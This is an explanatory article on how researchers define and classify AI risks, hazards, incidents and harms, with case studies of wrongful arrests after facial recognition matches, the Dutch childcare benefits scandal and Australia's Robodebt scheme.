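# Documented harms of AI systems and how researchers classify risks and harms

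## What counts as a risk, a hazard, an incident and a harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have contributed to deaths, wrongful arrests, lost welfare payments, fraud and the spread of non-consensual sexual images. Several organisations collect public reports of such events in databases, and researchers sort the reports into categories. Other researchers list harms that AI might cause but has not caused yet. Both groups use the words risk, hazard, incident and harm, but not always with the same meanings.

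Definitions affect how many incidents an archive counts. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit archive that opened in November 2020, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository already held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in mid-2024, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). Hoffmann and Frase (2023) compared the two archives in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* and found that their totals differed substantially. They thought the likely reasons were that the archives define AI harm differently and collect reports in different ways.

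### One flaw in a triage model

An invented example shows how the terms relate. A hospital's emergency department installs a model that scores each new patient's urgency from their age, symptoms and vital signs. Nurses see the score and decide who goes in first. The developers trained the model on old records that contained few young women with heart attacks, so it scores young women with chest pain too low.

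This flaw is a *hazard*, an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. It exists from the day the hospital switches the model on, whether or not anyone knows about it.

A *risk* is a possible harm, judged by how likely it is and how severe it would be. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), illustrate this with a chemical plant: the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. For the hospital, suppose that 40,000 patients arrive each year and that one in a thousand is a young woman whose heart attack the model scores too low. That makes 40 patients. If nurses overrule the score for 30 of them, ten wait too long, and if one long wait in ten leaves permanent damage, the hospital can expect about one such injury a year:

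40,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 1

The model gives a low score to a woman of 29, and she sits down in the waiting room. A cardiologist on the way home notices her grey face and takes her straight in for treatment. This is a *near miss*, an event that almost caused harm. A week later another young woman gets the same low score, but nobody notices that she is ill, and she waits three hours. That event, which has a specific date, place and patient, is an *incident*. The *realised harm* is the damage to her heart and the wages she loses while she recovers. A single incident can produce several harms, and Abercrombie and colleagues let their annotators list as many as they find.

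Near misses are harder to identify than the cardiologist example suggests. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If the hospital's software had cross-checked the patient's heart trace and corrected its own score, the editors would usually treat that as a working safeguard rather than a near miss. If a nurse catches a bad score, the event could count as either, because the nurses' job is to check every score and, under the guide, human operators and workflows can be part of an AI system.

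### Three definitions of an incident

There was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Aviation, by contrast, has clear definitions of its basic terms. Without equally clear definitions for AI, the editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases come in.

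The OECD's definition turns on whether harm happened. For Perset and Aranda, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
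- harm to property, communities or the environment

A *serious incident* involves a death or a grave version of these harms, such as an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A *disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A *hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not, and it is a *serious hazard* if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards and leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. They use "harm" for both potential and actual harm, so the phrase "realised harm" is useful for specifying actual harm.

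The AI Incident Database, by contrast, also counts near misses. According to Atherton and McGregor, its definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, whether the threat is to the environment, to property or to people. A danger that has not yet produced such an event, or that nobody has yet detected, is an *issue*. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), the editors added this category because reports without an event were accumulating in their queue. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

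AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) quote in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also covers events that have not caused harm. The event must be sudden, have come to public attention, and amount to some kind of crisis, loss or disruption, but it need only be one that "potentially causes harm".

| Whose terms | Harm happened | Harm nearly happened | A flaw is known, but no event has occurred |
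|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, in Perset and Aranda | Incident, serious incident or disaster | Hazard | Hazard or serious hazard |
| AI Incident Database, in Atherton and McGregor | Incident | Incident | Issue |
| AIAAIC, in Sidhu and colleagues | Incident | Incident, if the event is sudden and public | Not an incident |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in Hoffmann and Frase | Harm event | Near miss, a kind of harm issue | Harm issue |

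In 2016 an Uber car in self-driving mode ran a red light and nearly hit another car. The AI Incident Database lists this as incident number 8. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, so it doesn't count as an incident. AIAAIC's wording allows it to be counted, because the car could have caused harm.

Hoffmann and Frase describe three versions of a similar case, in which a self-driving car fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, it is an issue. The car has the same fault each time, and only luck determines the outcome. This is a good reason to record near misses somewhere, even if one does not call them incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted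 system for doing so.

It is often hard to tell which category an event belongs in. Annotators who applied an early classification scheme to 100 entries in the AI Incident Database marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. AIAAIC's taxonomy labels a harm "actual" if public reports explicitly state that it occurred, and "potential" if they suggest that it is reasonably likely, so the label partly depends on how thorough the reporting was.

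### The four elements of an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase's framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out what makes a harm an *AI* harm. It requires an entity, a harm that the entity experienced or could have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. A case that lacks any of these elements does not count as an AI harm.

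The entity can be a person, a company, a place or a piece of infrastructure. When CSET's researchers apply the framework to the AI Incident Database, they require the victim of a *tangible* harm, meaning an observable one such as an injury or a financial loss, to be specific and at least potentially identifiable. For *intangible* harm, which nobody can observe directly, they need only describe a group. One of their examples is an advertising system that showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names common among Black Americans.

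People can disagree about whether an event caused harm. An AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and viewers missed much of the game. Hoffmann and Frase observe that some people would call this a nuisance, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered distress. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones, and the researchers eventually stopped separating intangible harms that had happened from those that might happen. The progression from hazard to realised harm works well for physical injuries, such as a damaged heart, but is hard to apply to an insult or a loss of privacy.

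The framework leaves the definition of an AI system to each user. CSET's own definition includes machine learning but excludes rule-based and statistical formulas. It therefore excludes an equation for estimating kidney function that contained a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African-American patients. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the equation was directly linked to harm, but they do not count it as AI. It would fit AIAAIC's taxonomy, which also covers algorithmic and automation systems.

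Requiring this link excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi. The train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after maintenance, and its AI functions played no part. The AI Incident Database lists both the Delhi crash and the kidney formula. In its *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of 82 annotated incidents in information and communication met CSET's stricter definition, but only 6 of 15 in education did.

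### Caused, contributed to, implicated

CSET requires that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently, but the system need not be the only cause. Lawyers call this a but-for test. Atherton and McGregor recommend that their editors ask much the same question, whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. The instructions to CSET's annotators at the AI Incident Database are a little looser. Annotators answer "yes" if the harm *may* not have occurred had the technology acted differently, and can answer "maybe" if the link is unclear.

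The verbs *caused*, *contributed to* and *implicated* make claims of different strength. Saying that the triage model *caused* the patient's heart damage suggests that it was the main reason. It is more accurate to say that the model *contributed to* the damage, because the department was also short of staff that night and a tired nurse did not question the score. The patient might have been treated in time if any one of these three problems had been absent. *Implicated* is the most cautious verb. Atherton and McGregor use it to mean that the system played an important role in the chain of events behind an alleged harm. It does not imply that the system was solely responsible, that it had a defect, or that its developer broke the law. For example, a working voice-cloning tool is implicated when someone uses it to commit fraud.

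Some taxonomies sort incidents by the causes along this chain, and others by the resulting harm. Hoffmann's six mechanisms, which include AI failures, misuse and failures of human oversight, are categories of cause. Abercrombie and colleagues sort by harm and deliberately leave out causes so that their categories do not depend on any particular technology. A taxonomy of causes would classify the triage case as an AI failure, and arguably also as a failure of oversight, while a taxonomy of harms would classify it as a physical harm. If a hacker had lowered the patient's score, only the classification by cause would change. Sidhu and colleagues consider the two kinds of taxonomy compatible because they address different questions and a database can use both.

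### Worse off than what?

A but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so it needs a baseline. For most purposes, the useful baseline is how the person would have fared without the model. The person's earlier condition works poorly as a baseline in a hospital. The woman with chest pain was already ill when she arrived, so she could leave in better health than she came in even if she lost part of her heart muscle because of the three-hour wait.

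This comparison can show that a model harmed some patients even though it reduced the number overlooked. Suppose that nurses working alone would overlook 12 urgent patients in a month, and that nurses working with the model overlook eight. The nurses alone would have overlooked five of those eight anyway, so the model harmed three patients and helped seven others. An incident database might receive eight similar reports, although only three describe harm from the model, and it would receive none about the seven patients the model helped.

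"Without the model" is also ambiguous. It could mean nurses alone, the software that the hospital used before, or a better model that it could have bought, and the number of patients counted as harmed depends on which one is meant. For violations of rights, the baseline is instead what the person was entitled to. A patient whom the hospital ranks lower because of her race has suffered a violation even if she saw a doctor at once.

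### Whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm

Of the 40 young women whom the triage model scores too low each year, one suffers permanent damage. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the other 39 are harmed.

Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without him ever noticing her. Most people would agree that Beth did something wrong. Several philosophers have also defended the claim that she harmed Adam simply by putting him at risk, which Rowe calls the Risk Harm Thesis.

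Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two arguments for such a view. The first is that risks have harmful consequences, such as fear, but this does not help with Adam, who felt none. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, similarly argues that if putting people at risk is wrong in itself, their later distress cannot be the reason. The second, more promising argument is that being at risk already makes a person's life go worse. Adam does not want to be in danger, and Beth frustrates that wish whether or not he finds out. Risk can also reduce a person's freedom. Someone who lays a mine on one of two paths takes away a safe way home, even from a walker who happens to choose the other path. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the argument from desires as it applies to unwanted risks, but concedes that it is "widely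 unpopular".

The best argument against treating risk as a harm is that Adam's life went no worse. He walked home just as he would have if Beth had stayed in the bar. The risk he ran was a probability, and if that probability only reflects what somebody knew at the time, it is hard to see how it could have harmed him. Treating risk as a harm could also lead to double counting, because a pedestrian whom Beth did hit would have suffered one harm from the risk and another from the car. Bowen (2022), in *But You Could Have Hurt Me!*, concludes that risk is either not harmful or harmful only in a small range of cases, and that its moral importance must therefore lie elsewhere.

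For counting harms, Bowen's side has the stronger argument. If exposure were harm, the hospital would have 40 victims a year, and the figure would not distinguish the woman with the damaged heart from the women whom nurses treated promptly. Counting exposure separately preserves both numbers, and it does not excuse the hospital, which can wrong people without harming them. The other 39 women would get no redress under negligence law, however. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) explains that the law requires proof of actual damage, however foreseeable and unreasonable the risk was. Adar and Perry think this rule should change.

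## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Police in the United States use facial recognition to identify people in photographs, often stills from security cameras. The software sometimes matches a photograph to an innocent person who looks like the suspect, and officers have arrested innocent people as a result. Court files and news reports document these arrests, which are realised harms. Laboratory tests provide evidence of risk by measuring how often the software confuses two people.

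### From a photograph to an arrest

A search starts with a *probe*, the photograph of the unknown person. The software finds the person's face and converts it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face. It usually compares this template with one for every photograph in a *gallery*, such as a state's driver's licence photos, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests these systems, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that the score is not the probability of a match.

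The system then sorts the gallery by score. Airlines and other users who want an automatic answer set a threshold, and the system returns only photographs that score above it. Police have historically asked for a fixed number of candidates instead, however low their scores. If the list has 20 people, at least 19 of them are innocent, and all 20 are if the gallery has no photograph of the thief.

Detroit police had footage of a theft from a watch store. The Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search that wrongly matched it to Robert Williams, whose driver's licence photo resembled the thief, according to Digital Trends' *ACLU files complaint against Detroit police for false facial recognition arrest*. Detroit police put his picture in a six-photo lineup, and a witness picked it. The police arrested Williams in January 2020, more than a year after the theft, and held him for nearly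 30 hours, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation that later sued on his behalf.

The lineup did not independently confirm the match. The software had searched a large gallery for faces like the thief's, so its candidate was likely to look more like the thief than the other five people did. In the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant, a federal court wrote that putting a false match in a lineup "is likely to cause the false match to be selected". Yu and Wessler, two ACLU staff members, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind.

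In May 2026, the AI Incident Database added the case of Kimberlee Williams, which involved no lineup. In December 2019, someone posing as an account holder withdrew money from a bank branch in Potomac, Maryland. A bank investigator emailed a camera still to a list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name and photo of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

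The ACLU (2026) describes the police investigation in a letter to the county's police chief. The bank investigator told Montgomery County police that facial recognition had suggested Williams, but did not say who had run the search or how many other candidates it had produced. One detective wrote in an email that he was unsure how the bank had identified her and would need "a separate verification", but apparently nobody carried one out. Another detective compared the stills with her old arrest photos, decided that they showed the same woman, and applied for a warrant. In his application, he mentioned her 2017 arrest for bad cheques but not the facial recognition search.

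In June 2021, guards at a military base in Oklahoma checked Williams's ID while she was helping her daughter deliver food, and they found the warrant. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, before prosecutors dropped the last charges. She had never been to Maryland before, and her Facebook posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the withdrawals. She lost her job because of the arrest.

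The ACLU represents Williams, so it is not a neutral source, but it attached the bank's memo, the detective's email, the warrant application and the court dockets. In 2025 Williams developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often follows an infection, and her doctor thinks that flu she caught in jail is a likely cause. The ACLU concedes that this cannot be established. The link is doubtful because the syndrome usually begins within weeks of an infection, and hers began about four years later.

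Her arrest passes the but-for test, because without the match Maryland police would have had no reason to investigate a woman in Oklahoma. But the software only *contributed to* the arrest, because the detectives had a record showing that she worked in Oklahoma and they never checked whether she could have been in Maryland.

### Fifteen known cases

The latest count is 15 people wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches, according to the ACLU's press release *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (10 June 2026). Two months earlier, Yu and Wessler named 14 and gave the place and month of most of the arrests. The ACLU draws on lawsuits, police records and newspaper investigations, and its lawyers represent several of the people on the list.

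The press release announced a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, a crabber whom Florida police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. An employee had said the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, and the ACLU says police kept this from the court. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts Dillon as the fifteenth case, but he was already on the April list. The new case is probably that of a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville, and whose arrest journalists had revealed the week before.

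The Federation of American Scientists gives a different count in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, with at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. The ACLU's total seems to omit cases from Kentucky and Minnesota, since neither is among the ten states where its June release says such arrests have happened. Officials in Minnesota blamed facial recognition errors for the arrest of a man named Perryman, according to the ACLU of Minnesota. In Kentucky, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge ruled in November 2026 that Osorio could sue the detective, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.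 Adding both men would bring the ACLU's total to 17.

A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, alleges a far larger number, with thousands of unlawful arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. This is so far only an allegation, and the figure could not simply be added to a count of innocent people, because an arrest without enough evidence is unlawful even if the person turns out to be guilty.

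There are no reliable national totals for how many facial recognition searches US police run, how many arrests follow, or how many of the people arrested are innocent. Some cases probably never come to light, because defendants who don't know about a search cannot blame it for their arrest. The Montgomery County warrant application did not mention facial recognition, and the bank told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" Williams.

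Even the known cases can take years to emerge. Robert Williams's arrest was the first to become public, in 2020, but police in New Jersey and Detroit had each made a similar arrest in 2019. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public. The count of 15 is therefore a minimum, and its growth doesn't show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common. Atherton (2026) similarly warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that new entries in the AI Incident Database partly reflect what its editors happened to research.

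### What the laboratory tests measure

NIST tests facial recognition algorithms that developers submit. A *false negative* is a failure to link two photos of the same person. A *false positive*, the error that wrongful arrests start with, is a link between photos of two different people.

In 2019 NIST reported that false positive rates differed between demographic groups much more than false negative rates did. The ACLU's letter cites the study's best-known figure, that false positives were up to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces. The Security Industry Association, which has a commercial interest in the technology, says in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that the most accurate products in the same study showed "undetectable" differences between groups. The two readings are compatible because results varied greatly between algorithms.

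False positive rates still differ between demographic groups, and the size of the difference depends on the algorithm. NIST's explanation of its current results, updated in December 2025, describes searches of a gallery of about 350,000 people, using region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the gallery wrongly return somebody. With one algorithm, no other group's rate was more than three times as high, but with another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, so roughly 40% of searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery produced a false positive.

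Part of that 200-fold gap arises because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which created more chances for a mistake. NIST therefore also estimates an error rate per comparison. That rate was about four times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm, and about 60 times as high with another.

Age matters as well. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes separate tests that compare one pair of photos at a time, each pair showing two people of the same sex, age group and region. One algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

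The 2019 pattern has thus persisted in many products. However, NIST says some developers have since addressed it, and Biometric Update reports very low differences among the top-ranked algorithms. The 100-fold and 200-fold figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has doubled.

These tests use fairly good photographs, but police often have a blurred still. *Face Recognition* (Patrick Grother, NIST, 2026) shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a photo of a different person. Poor images may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm.

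The ACLU noted in 2023 that the first six people known to have been wrongly accused after a match were all Black. Yu and Wessler say that most of those on the longer list are too, though Kimberlee Williams and Dillon are white. The higher error rates found in laboratory tests may well be part of the reason. But NIST's formula for the number of false positives in a group also includes how often police search for people in that group and how many of its members are in the gallery. If a police gallery contained a disproportionate number of Black people, they would suffer more false matches even from an algorithm with equal error rates. Fifteen cases, found through lawsuits and journalism, are too few to separate these causes.

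### Ten false matches in one search

Very low error rates can still produce many false matches, because each search involves so many comparisons. Apple claims a false-match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which unlocks a phone by comparing a face with its owner's. Suppose that police used software with the same rate to search ten million photographs of people other than the suspect. The expected number of false matches would be

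10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

Because false-match rates differ between groups, a search can produce more false matches for one group than for another. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman to a man. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery produces 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 false matches on average, and a search for a man who is not in it produces 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008. The average is 25 times as high for a woman, although the gallery holds four times as many men as women.

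The multiplication works only if the software compares the probe with each photograph separately and applies a fixed threshold. Some algorithms use an index to avoid most of the comparisons, or adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, and their false positives may not increase with gallery size. When police ask for a fixed number of candidates, the length of the list determines how many innocent people are on it. A bigger gallery still makes a witness more likely to pick the wrong person, because the closest lookalike among ten million strangers will usually resemble the suspect more than the closest among ten thousand.

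The number of wrongful arrests depends on what police do with false matches, so even an exact count of false matches would not predict it. Imagine two police departments that use the same software. Each runs 1,000 searches and gets 10,000 false matches. The first requires evidence such as fingerprints or phone location data before a detective can ask for a warrant, and it arrests nobody by mistake. Detectives in the second rely on how similar the faces look. They pursue 20 of the false matches and arrest two innocent people.

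NIST's tests do not measure mistakes in these later steps, but the known cases show how important the steps are. According to Yu and Wessler, Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had full tattoo sleeves and the suspect did not. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man they wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

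### The police case for searching

The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more", in guidance that the ACLU of Florida quotes, and police chiefs do not defend arresting people on a match alone. They argue that the clue is valuable because a detective who has a picture of a thief but no name may have few other leads. NIST points out that if a search misses a guilty person, that person benefits and society loses.

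The best current software is very good at finding people. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The portrait ranked first even when he searched with a 2014 photograph in which his head was turned 90 degrees, although a few harder images failed. He expects a search to succeed if the software is recent, the person is in the gallery, and the photographs are good enough and not too far apart in time, with caveats that include twins and demographic differences.

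A facial recognition match helps an investigation only if officers would not have identified the person anyway. Accuracy tests do not measure how many crimes police solved with a search that they would not have solved without one. Fourteen wrongful arrests are known besides that of Robert Williams, so it is hard to maintain that his was an isolated mistake, as supporters of the technology did when he sued. But nobody can say how rare such mistakes are without knowing the number of searches.

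Much of the disagreement is about whether police can use matches as leads without making wrongful arrests. More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of the technology. Detroit still allows it, but under the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit, its officers can no longer request a warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. That rule addresses what went wrong in his case, but Kimberlee Williams's arrest involved no lineup, only a detective's judgment that two faces looked alike. General warnings offer less protection. According to Osorio's complaint, he was jailed even though his local police department already had a policy that a match was only a lead.

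## Automated benefit decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

A benefits agency that automates its decisions can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and a machine-learning model helped it choose which families to check. In the scheme now known as Robodebt, Australia's government pursued more than 400,000 people for welfare debts it had calculated unlawfully. Public inquiries examined both cases, so the evidence about what happened inside the agencies is unusually good.

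### How the Dutch tax authority chose families

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax authority's *risk classification model* scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Removing nationality might not have made the scores neutral, because a postcode can act as a *proxy* (stand-in) for nationality or ethnicity.

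A high score led officials to check the application and decide what to do, but did not itself take away the benefit. Officials often treated the rules as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, even if the missing sum was small. The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld rulings against parents. The head of the Dutch Data Protection Authority later described those rulings as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

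Officials also singled people out without the model. WTOP (2022) reported that an internal investigation found the tax office had told staff to judge fraud risk partly by people's nationality and appearance. The office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit, so officials' suspicions could become inputs to the model.

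In July 2020 the Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The tax authority should have removed its records of dual nationality in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the tax authority says the model stopped using the data in October 2018.

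The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021 for the use of nationality data, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that this money would return to the government's own budget. The regulator issued a second fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 for the blacklist. This fine was larger because the list also covered people who had nothing to do with childcare benefits, according to Dutch News (2022).

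### What Dutch families lost

The tax authority wrongly labelled Renate Wolbers and Jeroen Wolterink, a couple from Nijverdal, as fraudsters and told them to repay tens of thousands of euros. They fell deep into debt. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination concluded the affair caused psychological harm to them and their children. Their lawyer says nobody had established such a link in a civil case before.

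Some affected parents also had their children taken into care for a time. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the two daughters of Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, now 12 and 13, lived with a foster family and have only recently come home. The government had promised to review the files of all children removed from affected families, but in September 2026 the review was on hold. Without that review, it is hard to tell how often the benefit debts contributed to a removal.

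The government has assessed nearly all parents' compensation claims, but many parents are still waiting for additional damages. The foundation that handles many of these cases completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The total cost may also rise. In a ruling published in November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children, as the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) note in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

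The number of people compensated is a poor measure of the number harmed. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back. If these sources are right, the official count of affected parents is much too high, and the errors delayed help for genuine victims.

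### How averaging created false debts in Australia

Australian law bases many welfare payments on what a person earns in each fortnight, but Robodebt relied on annual figures. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Department of Human Services took a recipient's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them evenly across the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not show that their reported earnings were correct, the department demanded money back.

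An invented example shows the flaw. A student has no job from July to December and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. She then graduates, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January until the financial year ends in June. She earned nothing while she was on benefits, so she owes nothing.

Her earnings for the year are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Averaging spreads them over all 26 fortnights:

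26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000

The system now assumes that she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was studying, and that her benefit should have been lower by

(1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = 400

Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$5,200. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$5,720.

Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford found that almost no recipients with earnings had a steady income, according to ANU Reporter. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Whiteford writes that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

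The student would have had a chance to explain, but the process made this difficult, according to the official overview of the inquiry into the scheme, which the legal blog barnoldlaw reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If she had moved house and never saw the letter, the system averaged her income. If she confirmed online that she had earned A$26,000 that year, which was true, the system could still average it without warning her. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters, and its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, although the debts went back years. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

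About 80% of the letters the department sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% the error rate, but that figure leaves out false debts such as the student's. An internal analysis from 2014, before the scheme began, gives a better indication. It compared debts calculated by averaging income with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of the amounts differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A demand for the averaged amount would have been wrong in those cases, even if the person owed something.

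### The royal commission and the settlements

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2022 it set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the Cabinet proposal, which stated that the department would not change how it calculated overpayments.

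The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). People went without food to pay, and several died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. These accounts are evidence that the debts contributed to the deaths, but they cannot show that the debts were the only cause.

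In 2020 the government agreed to a first settlement worth A$1.2 billion. About 45% of the class members who received compensation got less than A$100, SBS News reported. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. These payments should arrive before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

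### Is dividing by 26 artificial intelligence?

The Dutch model learned from past cases, so it counts as AI under almost any definition. Robodebt's central calculation is simple enough to do on paper. Like the equation for kidney function, it falls outside CSET's definition of AI but fits AIAAIC's broader taxonomy. Excluding Robodebt lowers a database's incident count by only one, but it leaves more than 400,000 people out of the record, far more than the Dutch scandal adds.

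There is a good argument for the narrow definition. Machine-learning models can fail in ways that even their developers cannot explain, and researchers who study those failures will learn little from a faulty formula like Robodebt's. If an archive includes Robodebt, its editors may also find it hard to justify excluding spreadsheet errors at any other agency.

The broad definition is more useful for studying how automated decisions harm people. The Dutch regulator's objection to using nationality would apply equally if an official had written the scoring rule by hand. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) refers to "automated decision-making" in its recommendations. It proposes that people should have a clear way to challenge such decisions, that agencies should open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body should audit the systems.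 These measures would also have helped Dutch parents. A database can include both cases and label the technology used in each, so that users can filter out simple rules.

### How much of the harm came from the software

Robodebt's false debts came mainly from its averaging rule, and human involvement gave little protection because staff applied the same false assumption as the computer. In July 2015, a year before the online system went live, the department started a manual version that also relied on averaging. In early 2017 it added a manual step before the system could calculate an averaged debt, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

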